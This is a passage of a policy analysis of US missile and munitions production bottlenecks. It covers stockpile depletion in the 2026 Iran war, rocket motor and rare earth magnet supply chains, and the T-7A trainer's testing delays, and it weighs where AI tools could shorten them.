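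The comparison also depends on which years it covers. GAO warned in 2024 that some of the investments would take several years to have their full effect, and Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, agrees that the full results are still to come. The Javelin's capacity has now grown by about as much as GMLRS output had in 2024, so a comparison that ended in 2026 would make Javelin production look slow to grow rather than unable to grow. Earlier purchases seem to have determined how soon production could grow after the invasion, but they probably matter less to how far it can eventually grow.

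### Which delays AI could shorten

AI is well suited to tracking obsolescence. A missile contains thousands of parts, and a system that continually compared parts lists with suppliers' notices and sales records could warn a program office years before a chip became unavailable. The office could then buy a lifetime supply or start a redesign while the old part was still on sale. One missile program told GAO that its electronics could soon take 34 months to arrive instead of 19. It used early funding to order some parts in advance and kept the lead time at 19 months. Good forecasts would help more programs order parts early enough to avoid such delays.

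But the Stinger's problem was only partly a lack of information. Raytheon knew about the missing seeker parts within about two months of the invasion. Nobody had replaced them earlier because the Army was not planning to buy more missiles. The PAC-3 MSE office managed its parts well without modern AI because it had a continuing program and a budget.

Mapping suppliers might have saved more time. A study from the 2010s, cited by Loidolt, found that 98 percent of the critical components in the lower tiers of the supply chains for 35 munitions had a single or sole source. By one estimate, the supply chains for solid rocket motors include about 1,000 lower-tier companies. AI could trace the links between suppliers far faster than analysts could, but only with records that the Pentagon often lacks. Loidolt proposes that contracts require manufacturers and their suppliers to report how much they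 could produce in a surge, which would provide some of the missing data.

If such a map had shown in May 2022 that the new Stingers would need more motors, and Raytheon had ordered them within a month, the motor contract would have come about 21 months earlier. Whether the missiles would also have come 21 months earlier depends on the seeker, the workforce and any motors already in stock.

AI could also save months on redesign. The new Stinger sensor had to match the old one in size and function, so the engineers had a clear specification and an existing device to compare it with. AI could propose circuits, simulate them and draft the test plan. The manufacturer would still have to build and qualify the sensors, and a missile with a finished seeker still needs a motor.

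The Javelin program already uses AI to forecast demand, according to Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* (2026). Its suppliers can now see the program's needs further in advance, which should help them order materials in time. Each supplier still spent eight to ten months preparing for the higher production rate, including getting tooling, test equipment and, in some cases, more floor space.

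Skilled labor may be the slowest input, as Loidolt suggests. AI could help record what experienced assemblers know before they retire and give new workers step-by-step guidance. But AI could not have given Raytheon's new staff years of practice in 2022, and robots for such delicate work would also have needed development and testing.

The surest remedy would have been to keep buying Stingers, and AI would not have made that decision much easier. At the 2022 contract price of about $480,000 each, buying 200 missiles a year for 18 years would have cost roughly $1.7 billion, or perhaps less, since that price probably includes some of the cost of restarting the line. The Army would have had a working production line and 3,600 more missiles, but for most of those years it would have been buying weapons that its own planners said it did not need.

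## Interceptors and cruise missiles after the 2026 war with Iran

PAC-3 MSE production grew faster than production of the other three missiles Loidolt compared, but it was still far too slow for the war with Iran. The United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. In the 39 days before a ceasefire in April, US forces fired about two years' production of Patriot interceptors and more than a thousand each of two types of cruise missile. Fighting resumed in July, and in November President Trump was considering whether to resume the war again, according to Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026).

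### How many missiles the war used

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret, so the public figures are estimates. The most detailed come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose paper *Last Rounds?* explains the method. CSIS adds up 20 years of deliveries listed in Pentagon budget documents, deducts 5 percent for training and testing, and subtracts missiles sent to Ukraine or fired in earlier campaigns. To estimate how many missiles US forces fired during the war with Iran, it uses Pentagon statements, data from Gulf states, the forces in the region and past patterns of use.

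The stocks and numbers fired in this table are CSIS estimates from May 2026, reported in Altman's *Severity Of America’s Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (2026). The shares are calculated from these estimates.

| Missile | Purpose | Stock before the war | Fired in 39 days | Share fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Intercepts aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles | About 2,500 | 1,060–1,430 | 42–57% |
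| THAAD | Intercepts ballistic missiles, higher and farther away | About 400 | 190–290 | 48–73% |
| Tomahawk | Hits land targets from ships and submarines | About 3,100 | Over 1,000 | About a third |
| JASSM | Hits land targets from aircraft | Over 4,000 | Over 1,100 | Over a quarter |
| Precision Strike Missile | Hits land targets from army launchers | Under 100 | 40–70 | At least 40% |

The Patriot figures don't show how much of the PAC-3 MSE stock has been used, because CSIS counts about a thousand older PAC-3 interceptors together with the MSE, and the number fired may include even older types.

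*Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a study for the think tank JINSA, puts the shares at 52 percent for both Patriot and THAAD, 27 percent for Tomahawk and 42 percent for JASSM-ER, the extended-range JASSM. Its JASSM share is higher than CSIS's mainly because CSIS also counts the shorter-range version. Its Tomahawk share is lower because it uses a press figure of 850 from the first month of the war, and later reports put the total above 1,000.

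The THAAD estimates are the least settled. CSIS has put the prewar stock at about 360, 400 and 452 at different times. In July, Defense News (2026) reported CSIS's estimate that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors were left, a fall of about 38 percent. That percentage matches a fall from 452 to 278. A fall from 452 to 234 would be 48 percent. Three people familiar with the stockpile told CNN that the July estimates were close to the government's internal figures, according to a copy of the story on KQ2.

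By November, after the renewed fighting, CSIS estimated that stocks had fallen from prewar levels by about two-thirds for Patriot interceptors, half for THAAD interceptors, and a third each for Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

The United States still has plenty of guided bombs, and CSIS judges that it has enough munitions to fight Iran again. But according to *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026), these bombs have ranges of under 300 miles, so aircraft have to come closer to enemy defenses to use them. Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles have no good substitute for stopping ballistic missiles.

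A shortage of interceptors reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, though it says publicly that it has everything it needs.

### How AI changes the rate of use

Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helps military staffs find and select targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Over the whole 39 days, they struck more than 13,000, an average of about 333 a day.

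This is only weak evidence that AI emptied the stocks sooner. The figure counts targets, not missiles, and it doesn't show how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven. But the timing of missile use makes the effect plausible. According to CSIS, US forces relied heavily on long-range missiles in the first few days and switched mostly to shorter-range weapons as they destroyed Iran's air defenses. Any speed-up in targeting at the start would therefore have used up the scarcest missiles fastest.

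Maven may also have increased the total number of missiles fired, depending on the target list. If commanders had a fixed list, Maven let them finish it sooner with the same number of missiles. If it kept finding new targets that seemed worth a missile, they probably fired more. The estimates above for Tomahawk, JASSM and the Precision Strike Missile add up to roughly 2,200 missiles, so even at one missile per target, these weapons account for only about a sixth of the targets struck. Launchers also limited how many Tomahawks the Navy could fire, however quickly targets were found. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61 Tomahawks and has to return to port to reload, and CSIS thinks the Navy may have fired nearly all the Tomahawks it had in the region.

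Fast targeting may also have saved interceptors. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but after a week its launches were down 90 percent. If strikes on launchers and depots caused much of that fall, hitting them sooner saved many Patriot interceptors. Iran may also have been holding missiles back, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each factor contributed.

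The other way to save interceptors is to allocate shots better. No public report seems to credit AI with doing this in the war, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Ruhe and Cicurel give the doctrinal rate as two interceptors for each incoming projectile. Suppose each interceptor has a probability q of hitting, independently of the other. A crew that fires two at once always uses two, and both miss with probability (1 − q)². A crew that fires one, watches the result and fires again only after a miss has the same chance of failure, but on average it uses fewer:

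expected interceptors = 1 + (1 − q) = 2 − q

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, a crew that waits to see whether the first one hits before firing a second uses 1.2 interceptors per target on average instead of 2, and 4 percent of the incoming missiles get through either way. A 40 percent saving on 1,200 Patriot interceptors would be 480 interceptors, well over half a year of production.

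The real saving would be smaller because a ballistic missile often falls too fast for a second shot, and better software can shorten only the part of the delay spent on calculation and decision. Air defense computers also already predict where incoming missiles will land. AI could still help a commander decide when it is safe to wait, which matters more as interceptor stocks fall. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park expects that shortages may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions.

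The most obvious waste is firing a Patriot at a cheap drone, but US forces already did this rarely, according to CSIS. They may be able to save more when attacking. A JASSM costs $2.6 million, while a guided bomb that delivers the same 1,000 pounds costs less than $100,000. An AI system that identified earlier which targets were safe for aircraft to approach would let planners switch to bombs sooner. Firing even a tenth fewer JASSMs would have left about 110 more in stock.

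### Why replacement takes years

In June, Cancian told Federal News Network that rebuilding stocks would take from one year to four or five, with JASSM among the quickest and Tomahawk and Patriot among the slowest. The International Institute for Strategic Studies expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to rebuild, according to Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026).

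Factories produce 650 Patriots a year, but about half go to allies. At the remaining 325 a year, the United States would need 3.7 years to replace the 1,200 it fired. Ruhe and Cicurel get 1.8 years because they divide by total production. In practice, replacement will take longer than 3.7 years, because the United States had not ordered even 325 a year. Ruhe and Cicurel calculate that, under existing schedules, PAC-3 deliveries to US forces will average about 270 a year through fiscal 2029.

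Orders placed before the war largely determine what arrives in the first years after it. The United States has received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023. The next are due by April 2027, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they were bought in 2021. The 857 the Army requested for fiscal 2027 should start arriving in mid-2029 and complete the replacement by the end of that year. For Patriot, CSIS thinks full replacement depends on missiles requested for fiscal 2027, the first of which are due in May 2029.

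Existing factories could have made more missiles than the Pentagon ordered. For fiscal 2026, it bought 341 PAC-3 interceptors, although the normal production rate with one shift is 650 a year. It also bought about 60 Tomahawks, for which the normal rate is 250. Tomahawk purchases averaged 86 a year over the past decade. At 250 a year, the Navy would have bought about 1,640 more in that time, more than it fired at Iran.

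CSIS expects the JASSM stock to recover fairly quickly, because the Air Force ordered nearly 500 a year over the past decade and large deliveries are already on the way. Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that recovery will take 3.4 years, but they assume 325 missiles a year, fewer than the roughly 370 they expect the factory to deliver. The Precision Strike Missile stock should also recover soon, because the Army ordered 964 of them between fiscal 2024 and 2026, many times the prewar stock.

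Ruhe and Cicurel want stocks to exceed the prewar level and reach 3.5 times what the war used, enough for a war with China, a smaller one elsewhere and a reserve. They estimate the largest part of this by simply doubling the use against Iran, an assumption they call "back-of-the-envelope".

### Agreements, contracts and money

The Pentagon has responded mainly with framework agreements, which are multiyear understandings with manufacturers about future output, not contracts or appropriations. According to Ames, the first, for the PAC-3 MSE, dates from January 6, 2026, more than seven weeks before the war. The Pentagon already wanted more missiles, and the war made the agreements more urgent. The table gives approximate annual figures from CSIS and from Ruhe and Cicurel.

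| Missile | Before expansion | Agreed target |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 |
| Precision Strike Missile | 140 | 550 |
| JASSM-ER | 370 | No agreement |

Some of these figures are actual output and others are capacity, and the targets include missiles for foreign buyers. If allies still take half of the Patriot interceptors in 2030, US forces will get about 1,000 a year.

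CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes the large contracts that followed in the summer. In June the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin up to $35 billion for THAAD, and in August it announced a $22.9 billion Tomahawk contract with RTX, Raytheon's parent company. The largest was the PAC-3 MSE award of July 29, which raised the limit on an earlier order to $58.6 billion over seven years. Like the Stinger order in 2022, it lets work start before the two sides agree on a price. The U.S. Army noted that it committed no funds when it made the award. Ruhe and Cicurel found that about $4.5 billion of the $4.7 billion awarded in April was for missiles already owed to foreign customers.

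The Pentagon requested 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors for fiscal 2027, but funding for 2,936 of them, or 92 percent, depended on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In August CSIS described the bill's path through Congress as unclear. Without it, the regular budget would cover only 267 interceptors, fewer than the Pentagon bought the year before. The Army's overall missile request relied on reconciliation for $24.5 billion of its $36.6 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Army Seeks Massive $36.6 Billion Missiles Investment In FY ‘27*.

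In June the White House also asked Congress for $21 billion to replace munitions used against Iran. Ruhe and Cicurel object that this would pay for only one year of purchases, while factories need several years of predictable orders. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, calls the fiscal 2027 budget necessary but insufficient.

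Manufacturers have started to spend before all the funding is certain. Lockheed Martin has promised more than $9 billion to expand capacity, including a new center in Camden, Arkansas. Publicly traded companies with framework agreements reported 31 percent more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though the figure includes civilian business at RTX, Boeing and Honeywell. At a White House meeting in June, manufacturers still insisted that they needed appropriations to justify the investment.

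None of this is likely to have delivered a new Patriot interceptor yet. CSIS gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for the Pentagon's most advanced missiles. The fiscal 2027 budget documents project 34 months from contract to first delivery for Tomahawk. The PAC-3 MSE takes 34 to 36 months, according to Army Recognition's summary of the fiscal 2026 plans, so a missile ordered in July 2026 would arrive between May and July 2029.

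### Filling the production line

By Little's law, at a lead time of 36 months, or three years, the planned increase in PAC-3 MSE output means:

600 a year × 3 years = 1,800 missiles in process

2,000 a year × 3 years = 6,000 missiles in process

The manufacturer and its suppliers would need to have another 4,200 sets of motors, seekers and other parts in production. At the 2026 price of about $3.3 million per missile, these additional unfinished missiles would tie up about $7 billion, assuming that on average half the cost of each has already been spent. With a lead time of 34 months, the two totals would be 1,700 and about 5,670.

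To deliver 2,000 missiles during 2030, suppliers would have to start work at that rate during 2027. The uncertain funding for fiscal 2027 was so important because starting the missiles a year late would delay their delivery by a year, unless the lead time fell.

The lead time may well fall. According to CSIS, it grew from about 24 months to 36 or more because orders exceeded capacity, so some of the missiles "in process" are probably just orders waiting for a place on the production line. If new capacity removed that wait and brought the lead time back to 24 months, producing 2,000 missiles a year would require 4,000 in process instead of 6,000.

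### What AI could shorten

Less than seven months passed between the framework agreement for the PAC-3 MSE in January and the long-term contract in July. Instant contracting would have saved less time than that, because the April order had already let some work begin. The saving would be useful against a lead time of about three years, but only if the money is available.

AI might have saved more by predicting before the war how many missiles US forces would use. In a wargame in November 2024, they used 500 JASSM-ERs in three weeks of fighting against China. In the real war with Iran, a much weaker opponent, they used about 1,100 in less than six weeks, a similar weekly rate. Thousands of simulated campaigns could have given planners a better range of estimates and a stronger argument for buying more. But the Pentagon had heard warnings for years that it needed more missiles. A congressional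 commission called American production "grossly inadequate" in 2024, yet the Pentagon bought PAC-3s for fiscal 2026 at about half the normal factory rate.

The main delays in the factories come from suppliers and skilled work. Qualifying a second supplier for a part can take years of testing and certification, according to Ruhe and Cicurel, and AI could shorten mainly the paperwork. Electronics are a particular problem because designers built the seeker, processor and data link into the airframe of some missiles to save money. AI can now help redesign a processor quickly, but changing the processor in one of these missiles means qualifying the entire weapon again.

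Final assembly of the PAC-3, like that of the Stinger, still depends on skilled manual work, and Lockheed Martin's expansion calls for 50 percent more jobs at its Camden plant. The company would have to train the new workers, or show that robots can do the work on live interceptors, while trying to more than triple its output.

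## Rocket motors and rare earth magnets: two inputs that hold up many weapons

Lockheed Martin can triple its output of PAC-3 MSE interceptors only if its suppliers can keep up. Two of the inputs it needs, solid rocket motors and rare earth magnets, also go into many other missiles, so a shortage of either can delay several weapons. A solid rocket motor, which is a case filled with solid propellant, propels most tactical missiles and interceptors. The electric motors that move a missile's fins use rare earth magnets, which are small and very strong. The United States makes most of its own rocket motors but depends heavily on China for magnets.

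### From six motor makers to two

The United States had six makers of solid rocket motors in 1995 and two by 2017, according to figures from the software firm Govini in Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Northrop Grumman and L3Harris have since bought those two. One motor maker estimated that the number of its suppliers had fallen from about 5,000 to 1,000 over 20 years, according to GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors*, and the Pentagon thought at the time that its orders could sustain only two manufacturers.

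The motor factories themselves may be able to produce more. Northrop was producing 30 million pounds of propellant and had capacity for 50 million, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. Propellant weight is a rough measure of how many motors they can make, though, because one large space booster holds as much propellant as thousands of small missile motors.

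The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive, and propellants and other energetic parts can take a year. L3Harris's chief executive argued in September 2025 that a third motor maker would only end up waiting behind the existing makers for parts from the same suppliers. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but the long lead times support his argument.

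Some of these shortages are cheap to fix. After L3Harris paid for tooling at a supplier of motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. L3Harris has spent more than $30 million directly on modernizing its suppliers and expanding their workforce, which is small compared with the missile contracts of 2026. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, lists nine investments in the motor industry since December 2024, worth $191 million. About $133 million went to firms that work on parts and materials, and the rest went to Anduril, a new motor maker.

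### One source of a key chemical

Solid propellant contains an oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen it needs to burn. In American missiles this is usually ammonium perchlorate, and the only US-based source is American Pacific, or AMPAC. That makes AMPAC a sole-source supplier, the only firm that makes, or is approved to make, a given part or material. Roaten's *Rocket fuel* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the number of approved sources had increased, but he may have been counting foreign ones. Northrop has spent more than $100 million on its own production line. TechCrunch's *Anduril opens solid rocket motor factory amidst ongoing chemical chokepoint* reports that military certification has slowed it down.

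The industry knows the danger of relying on one plant. In 1988 an accident destroyed AMPAC's plant in Nevada, along with much of its documentation. Utah Business (2026) reports that the company built and started a replacement in Cedar City, Utah, in just over a year. That is very fast for a chemical plant, but the government badly needed the product, local officials hurried the permits, and the staff already knew how to make it.

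AMPAC is adding a third line, which should raise capacity by more than 50 percent. Its parent company approved up to $100 million for the project in June 2025 and expected to finish in 2026, according to Utah Business (2025). The new buildings replicate the old ones, including their equipment, piping and controls. AMPAC's president explains that two batches can match on a specification sheet and still behave differently in a propellant, and that some of the missiles using the material passed qualification decades ago.

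In 2025, Nammo, a Norwegian company that makes rocket motors for some American weapons, discovered that the only supplier of one of its propellant ingredients was going out of business. A Nammo vice president told Breaking Defense that changing an ingredient can require the company to redevelop and requalify the propellant, then possibly requalify the motor, and then possibly the missile.

A second supplier can prevent this, but somebody has to pay for it before the emergency. Helicon, a small Florida firm, wants to become the second source of a binder used in most solid rocket motors. In January 2026 it was still waiting for a $15 million Pentagon contract, which federal budget problems had delayed. The contract is worth less than the price of five PAC-3 MSE interceptors. Helicon expects that qualifying production and starting deliveries will take 18 months to two years once the money arrives.

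### What the motor makers have delivered

L3Harris could expand production soonest because it was already making motors. By December 2025 it had raised output of GMLRS motors by nearly 80 percent, according to L3Harris (2025). The first order for its new building in Camden, Arkansas, was just arriving then.

That building began with a $215.6 million agreement with the Pentagon, signed in April 2023. Any federally funded construction needs an environmental review, but the government did not identify the need for one at Camden until 2024 (L3Harris, *Factories of the Future*, 2024). The company used the wait to finish its designs and buy equipment. It broke ground in February 2025 (L3Harris, 2025) and opened the plant in October 2026 (Singsit, *L3Harris opens Arkansas rocket motor facility to expand GMLRS output*, 2026). The project took 22 months to reach groundbreaking and another 20 months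 for construction and equipment. An AI system that compared the agreement with the law in April 2023 could have flagged the need for a review immediately, perhaps saving several months.

How much the plant adds is unclear. L3Harris first said it would increase annual capacity by more than 30 percent, while Singsit reports that it should double existing capacity. The two figures may use different baselines. L3Harris has also pledged more than $1 billion for its site in Virginia, according to CSIS.

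Among the newcomers, X-Bow has the clearest production record. It has completed its first major production contract, for more than 2,100 motors, according to Seapower Magazine's *X-Bow Awarded Nearly $70M to Develop Advanced Booster for Future Navy Missiles* (2026). Under the new award, X-Bow will take 12 months to develop the booster, which must then pass qualification. The Navy plans to field the missile in early fiscal 2031, about four years after the award, though the rest of the missile accounts for some of that time.

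Anduril built a rocket motor factory in Mississippi in 18 months and opened it in August 2025. It expected to reach about 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026 (Cushman, *Anduril RMS opens SRM production facility in Mississippi*). In March 2026 its older, smaller plant was still working through development and qualification, Janes reported. In late June a motor exploded on a test stand, but nobody was hurt. The company called the failure routine, while insiders described a program already behind schedule (Popa 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*). Both accounts could be right, since failures are normal in development and each one takes time to investigate.

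Ursa Major took a new motor from a blank page to its first test in four months (Losey, *Ursa Major tests long-range rocket motor for Army as firm eyes growth*, 2024). Northrop built and fired a new motor in less than a year (Bloomberg, *Northrop Races to Test Rocket Motor to Help Replenish US Stocks*, 2025). Design is no longer the slow part, but one successful firing shows only that one motor worked once, which is far short of what qualification requires.

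In October 2026, almost two years after Ursa Major's quick test, the Navy awarded the company $137 million to develop and qualify two other motors (Singsit, 2026, *Ursa Major wins $137m US contract for CAAM and NMM rocket motors*). General Dynamics, which is becoming a second source for GMLRS, planned its qualification builds for 2026 (Lockheed Martin, 2025). Hoffmann (2026) argues in *Slow Burn*, a survey of the Western industry, that real diversification depends on qualification and on the newcomers' own supply chains.

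Northrop does some of this work early by building a demonstrator motor every year to try out new materials, methods and suppliers before a production program needs them.

The use of AI in rocket motor production has so far mostly involved data. According to Defense and Munitions, X-Bow has signed up for an AI platform from a Lockheed Martin subsidiary. Its first application is a secure AI agent, an early step toward controlling who can use X-Bow's factory data. The company hopes to improve process control and raise output later, but the announcement lists no gains so far.

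Software has also given at least one useful warning. Govini, which analyzes defense supply chains, says it had flagged Accurate Energetic Systems in its data because so many parts of the motor industry lacked a backup. The Tennessee firm supplied explosives to that industry, and an explosion there killed 16 people in October 2025. Even with the warning, a backup would have required another plant with its own trained workers and approvals.

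### Magnets and Chinese export licenses

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that occur mixed together and are hard to separate. Neodymium magnets are the strongest, but they weaken when hot, so manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate more heat and are common in aircraft and radars.

China's share increases at each stage of the supply chain. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, separated and refined 91 percent, and made 94 percent of sintered magnets, the main high-performance type. A new mine elsewhere is therefore of limited use by itself. MP Materials, which owns the large American mine at Mountain Pass, California, sold much of its output to China for processing until April 2025.

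In April 2025, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. In October it announced broader rules that covered five more elements and some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Under these rules, China would generally refuse licenses to foreign military users. After President Trump met President Xi at the end of October, China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, but kept the April license requirements. China had imposed major restrictions and suspended some of them within about seven months, far less time than it takes to build a magnet plant.

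Weapons use small quantities of rare earth magnets. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that each F-35 fighter contains about 50 pounds of samarium magnets. Building 156 aircraft a year would therefore take roughly 3.5 tonnes, and ten years' supply would weigh only about 35 tonnes. A stockpile of finished magnets could protect F-35 production while new plants are built, but the government or the manufacturers would have to buy the magnets while China was still selling them.

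Some delays come from American law. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month because a magnet in one of the aircraft's pumps contained a Chinese alloy that procurement rules forbade. The magnet worked properly, and a waiver ended the stoppage. AI could probably find such parts much sooner, given good supplier records. Finding them will matter more from January 2027, when a December 2023 law is due to extend the ban to magnets whose materials were mined or refined in China.

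### The American magnet plants

In December 2021, MP Materials announced its first magnet plant, in Fort Worth, Texas. It broke ground in April 2022, began trial magnet production in January 2025, and planned its first commercial deliveries for the end of that year.

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with MP is much larger. It commits the Pentagon to buy $400 million of MP's preferred stock and guarantees a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for MP's neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. It also guarantees buyers for everything a second magnet plant produces in its first ten years. In January 2026, MP chose a site for that plant in Northlake, Texas. MP expects to start commissioning the plant in 2028 and to reach a capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year across both plants. A separate $150 million loan is for separating the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which the plants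 would otherwise have to import to make heat-resistant magnets.

Mountain Pass's previous owner, Molycorp, expanded when Chinese restrictions drove up prices around 2010, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices had fallen. Any new producer has to expect that China could lower prices again. The government's guaranteed price largely removes that risk, which better AI would not do.

The table compares the steps for both inputs. One of its timetables is from Avio USA, the American arm of an Italian rocket motor maker. Avio USA broke ground in Virginia in September 2026 and expects to start production in early 2029.

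| Step | Rocket motors | Magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and design | 22 months at Camden | 4 months at Fort Worth, from announcement to groundbreaking |
| Building and equipment | 18 months for Anduril, 20 for L3Harris, about 27 planned by Avio | 33 months at Fort Worth, up to the first trial magnets |
| Trial runs | 4 to 12 months to the first firing of a new design | About 11 months planned at Fort Worth |
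| Qualification | 18 to 24 months for Helicon's binder, including start-up; often years for a new motor | Varies, since each customer tests the magnets in its own equipment |

Companies can overlap some of these steps, as L3Harris did when it bought equipment during the environmental review, so adding up a column would overstate the total time.

### Could AI find substitutes?

If AI could find a good magnet without rare earths, or a propellant without ammonium perchlorate, these supply chains would matter much less. But a substitute propellant would start the sequence Nammo described, from the propellant through the motor to the missile. AMPAC is copying its own buildings pipe by pipe to avoid subtly changing the ammonium perchlorate it already makes. A different chemical would need far more testing, even if AI predicted its behavior well.

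AI is already producing candidate materials for magnets. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Nature* on MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties. They used it to propose magnetic materials with a low supply risk, but the material they reported making was designed for stiffness instead. They had asked for 200 gigapascals and measured 169, a good result for a first attempt. In October 2025, researchers at the University of New Hampshire published a database of 67,573 magnetic compounds that they had extracted from scientific papers using AI. They identified 25 compounds that nobody had previously recognized as staying magnetic at high temperatures.

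A compound that stays magnetic when hot may still make a poor permanent magnet. It must also resist demagnetization, and that resistance depends on its microscopic grain structure as well as its crystal structure. Manufacturers must then produce it by the tonne, shape it without cracking it, protect it from corrosion and show that it works inside an actuator.

Iron nitride, a magnet material that contains no rare earths, has been slow to reach full-scale production. Researchers reported its unusually strong magnetization in 1972, and Niron Magnetics, an American company, planned to open its first full-scale plant in 2027. Much of that delay came from weak demand and a long dispute over whether the early measurements were right. AI might have settled the dispute sooner, but the company still had to learn how to turn the material into useful magnets.

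In a more encouraging case, Honda and the magnet maker Daido Steel developed a hybrid-car motor after China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Its magnets needed no dysprosium or terbium. The companies announced it in 2016, before modern AI tools existed. They had improved a known type of magnet and redesigned the motor around it, which is much easier than introducing a new compound.

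AI could probably shorten this kind of work considerably, because it can search combinations of magnet, motor shape and cooling, and engineers can test the best ones in ordinary equipment. The gain would be greatest for weapons still in design, because their planned tests would cover the new magnet anyway. For a missile already in production, the manufacturer would have to qualify the changed actuator separately, and until then the old magnets would still need Chinese licenses.

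## The T-7A trainer: digital design and the time taken by testing

Changing a magnet in an existing missile means retesting the affected parts, but a new aircraft must be tested in full. Engineers have long hoped that computer models could replace much of that testing. The T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet that will train US Air Force pilots, is a useful case because enough time has passed to check the promises made about it. Boeing designed it with the Swedish company Saab to replace the T-38, which entered service in 1961.

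Boeing used digital engineering for the T-7A, designing and testing it with linked computer models that stay in use through production. Jackson (2020), in *Computer screen to first flight in three years*, an article for Boeing, reported that the aircraft went from computer screen to first flight in 36 months, with 80 percent fewer assembly hours and half the software development time. Barbara Barrett, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that with digital prototyping "timetables are collapsed". The Air Force expected its first aircraft in 2023 and initial operational capability in 2024. Seck (2026), in *Too easy to fly?*, reported that the T-7A had still not formally entered service in November 2026 and could do so in 2027.

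### What took three years

Boeing needed the 36 months to fly a prototype for the competition that came before the contract. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk begins US production* (2021) counts them from a "firm concept", so they exclude the work done to reach that concept. Two prototypes first flew in late 2016, and the Air Force chose Boeing in September 2018. The contract was worth up to $9.2 billion, and the Air Force plans to buy 351 aircraft and 46 simulators.

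The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, considers the prototypes substantially different from the later test aircraft. It will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation, according to its *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. The prototypes' famous first flight was therefore not the first flight of the aircraft the Air Force is buying.

Computers saved time in both design and assembly. Air Force Times' *The T-7 takes shape* (2021) reports that simulations of airflow gave the designers their aerodynamic data seven to nine months earlier than wind-tunnel models would have. In assembly, mechanics no longer have to drill holes for tens of thousands of fasteners by hand, because suppliers drill the holes in their parts precisely enough beforehand. Boeing said this method had cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80 percent, according to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer*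 (2023).

That figure comes from the manufacturer but is plausible, since hand drilling is slow and mistakes take time to repair. The saving will matter most when Boeing is building 48 aircraft a year, the rate the Air Force planned in 2023 for the early 2030s. The first production order was for only 14, according to Shephard Media's *USAF's T-7A Red Hawk programme progresses with low-rate production*.

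Boeing took 36 months to go from a firm concept to the first flight, so it had the concept around the end of 2013. If the T-7A reaches initial operational capability in late 2027, the process will have taken about 14 years. An AI system that turned the concept into a flying prototype instantly would have saved three of those years. By Amdahl's law, that is a speedup of 14/11, or about 1.27. Better design tools could have saved somewhat more, because engineers also did a lot of design work after the first flight in 2016, especially on the ejection seats.

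### From 2024 to 2027

When a T-7A pilot ejects, an explosive cord breaks the canopy glass, small rockets push the seats out through the hole, and software times the parachute. Until 2016, the Air Force limited only the chance of an incapacitating injury, to 5 percent. It then added the same limit for moderate injuries such as concussion. When development began in 2018, the program saw no significant schedule risks. By December 2021, it rated qualification of the escape system a high risk, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Advanced Pilot Training (APT) Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022).

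To test the system, engineers fix a cockpit to a sled, strap in instrumented manikins, send the sled down a track and fire both ejection seats. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) reported that more than 15 months passed between a test in late 2021 and the next successful one. That gap was about twice the time Boeing had saved on wind-tunnel models. Meanwhile, the Air Force would not let its own pilots fly the test aircraft.

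Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in May 2023 that the promise of digital design had been "over-hyped". He thought digital tools were much more efficient than moving piles of documents around, but did not think they could predict how an unfamiliar design would work. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he said.

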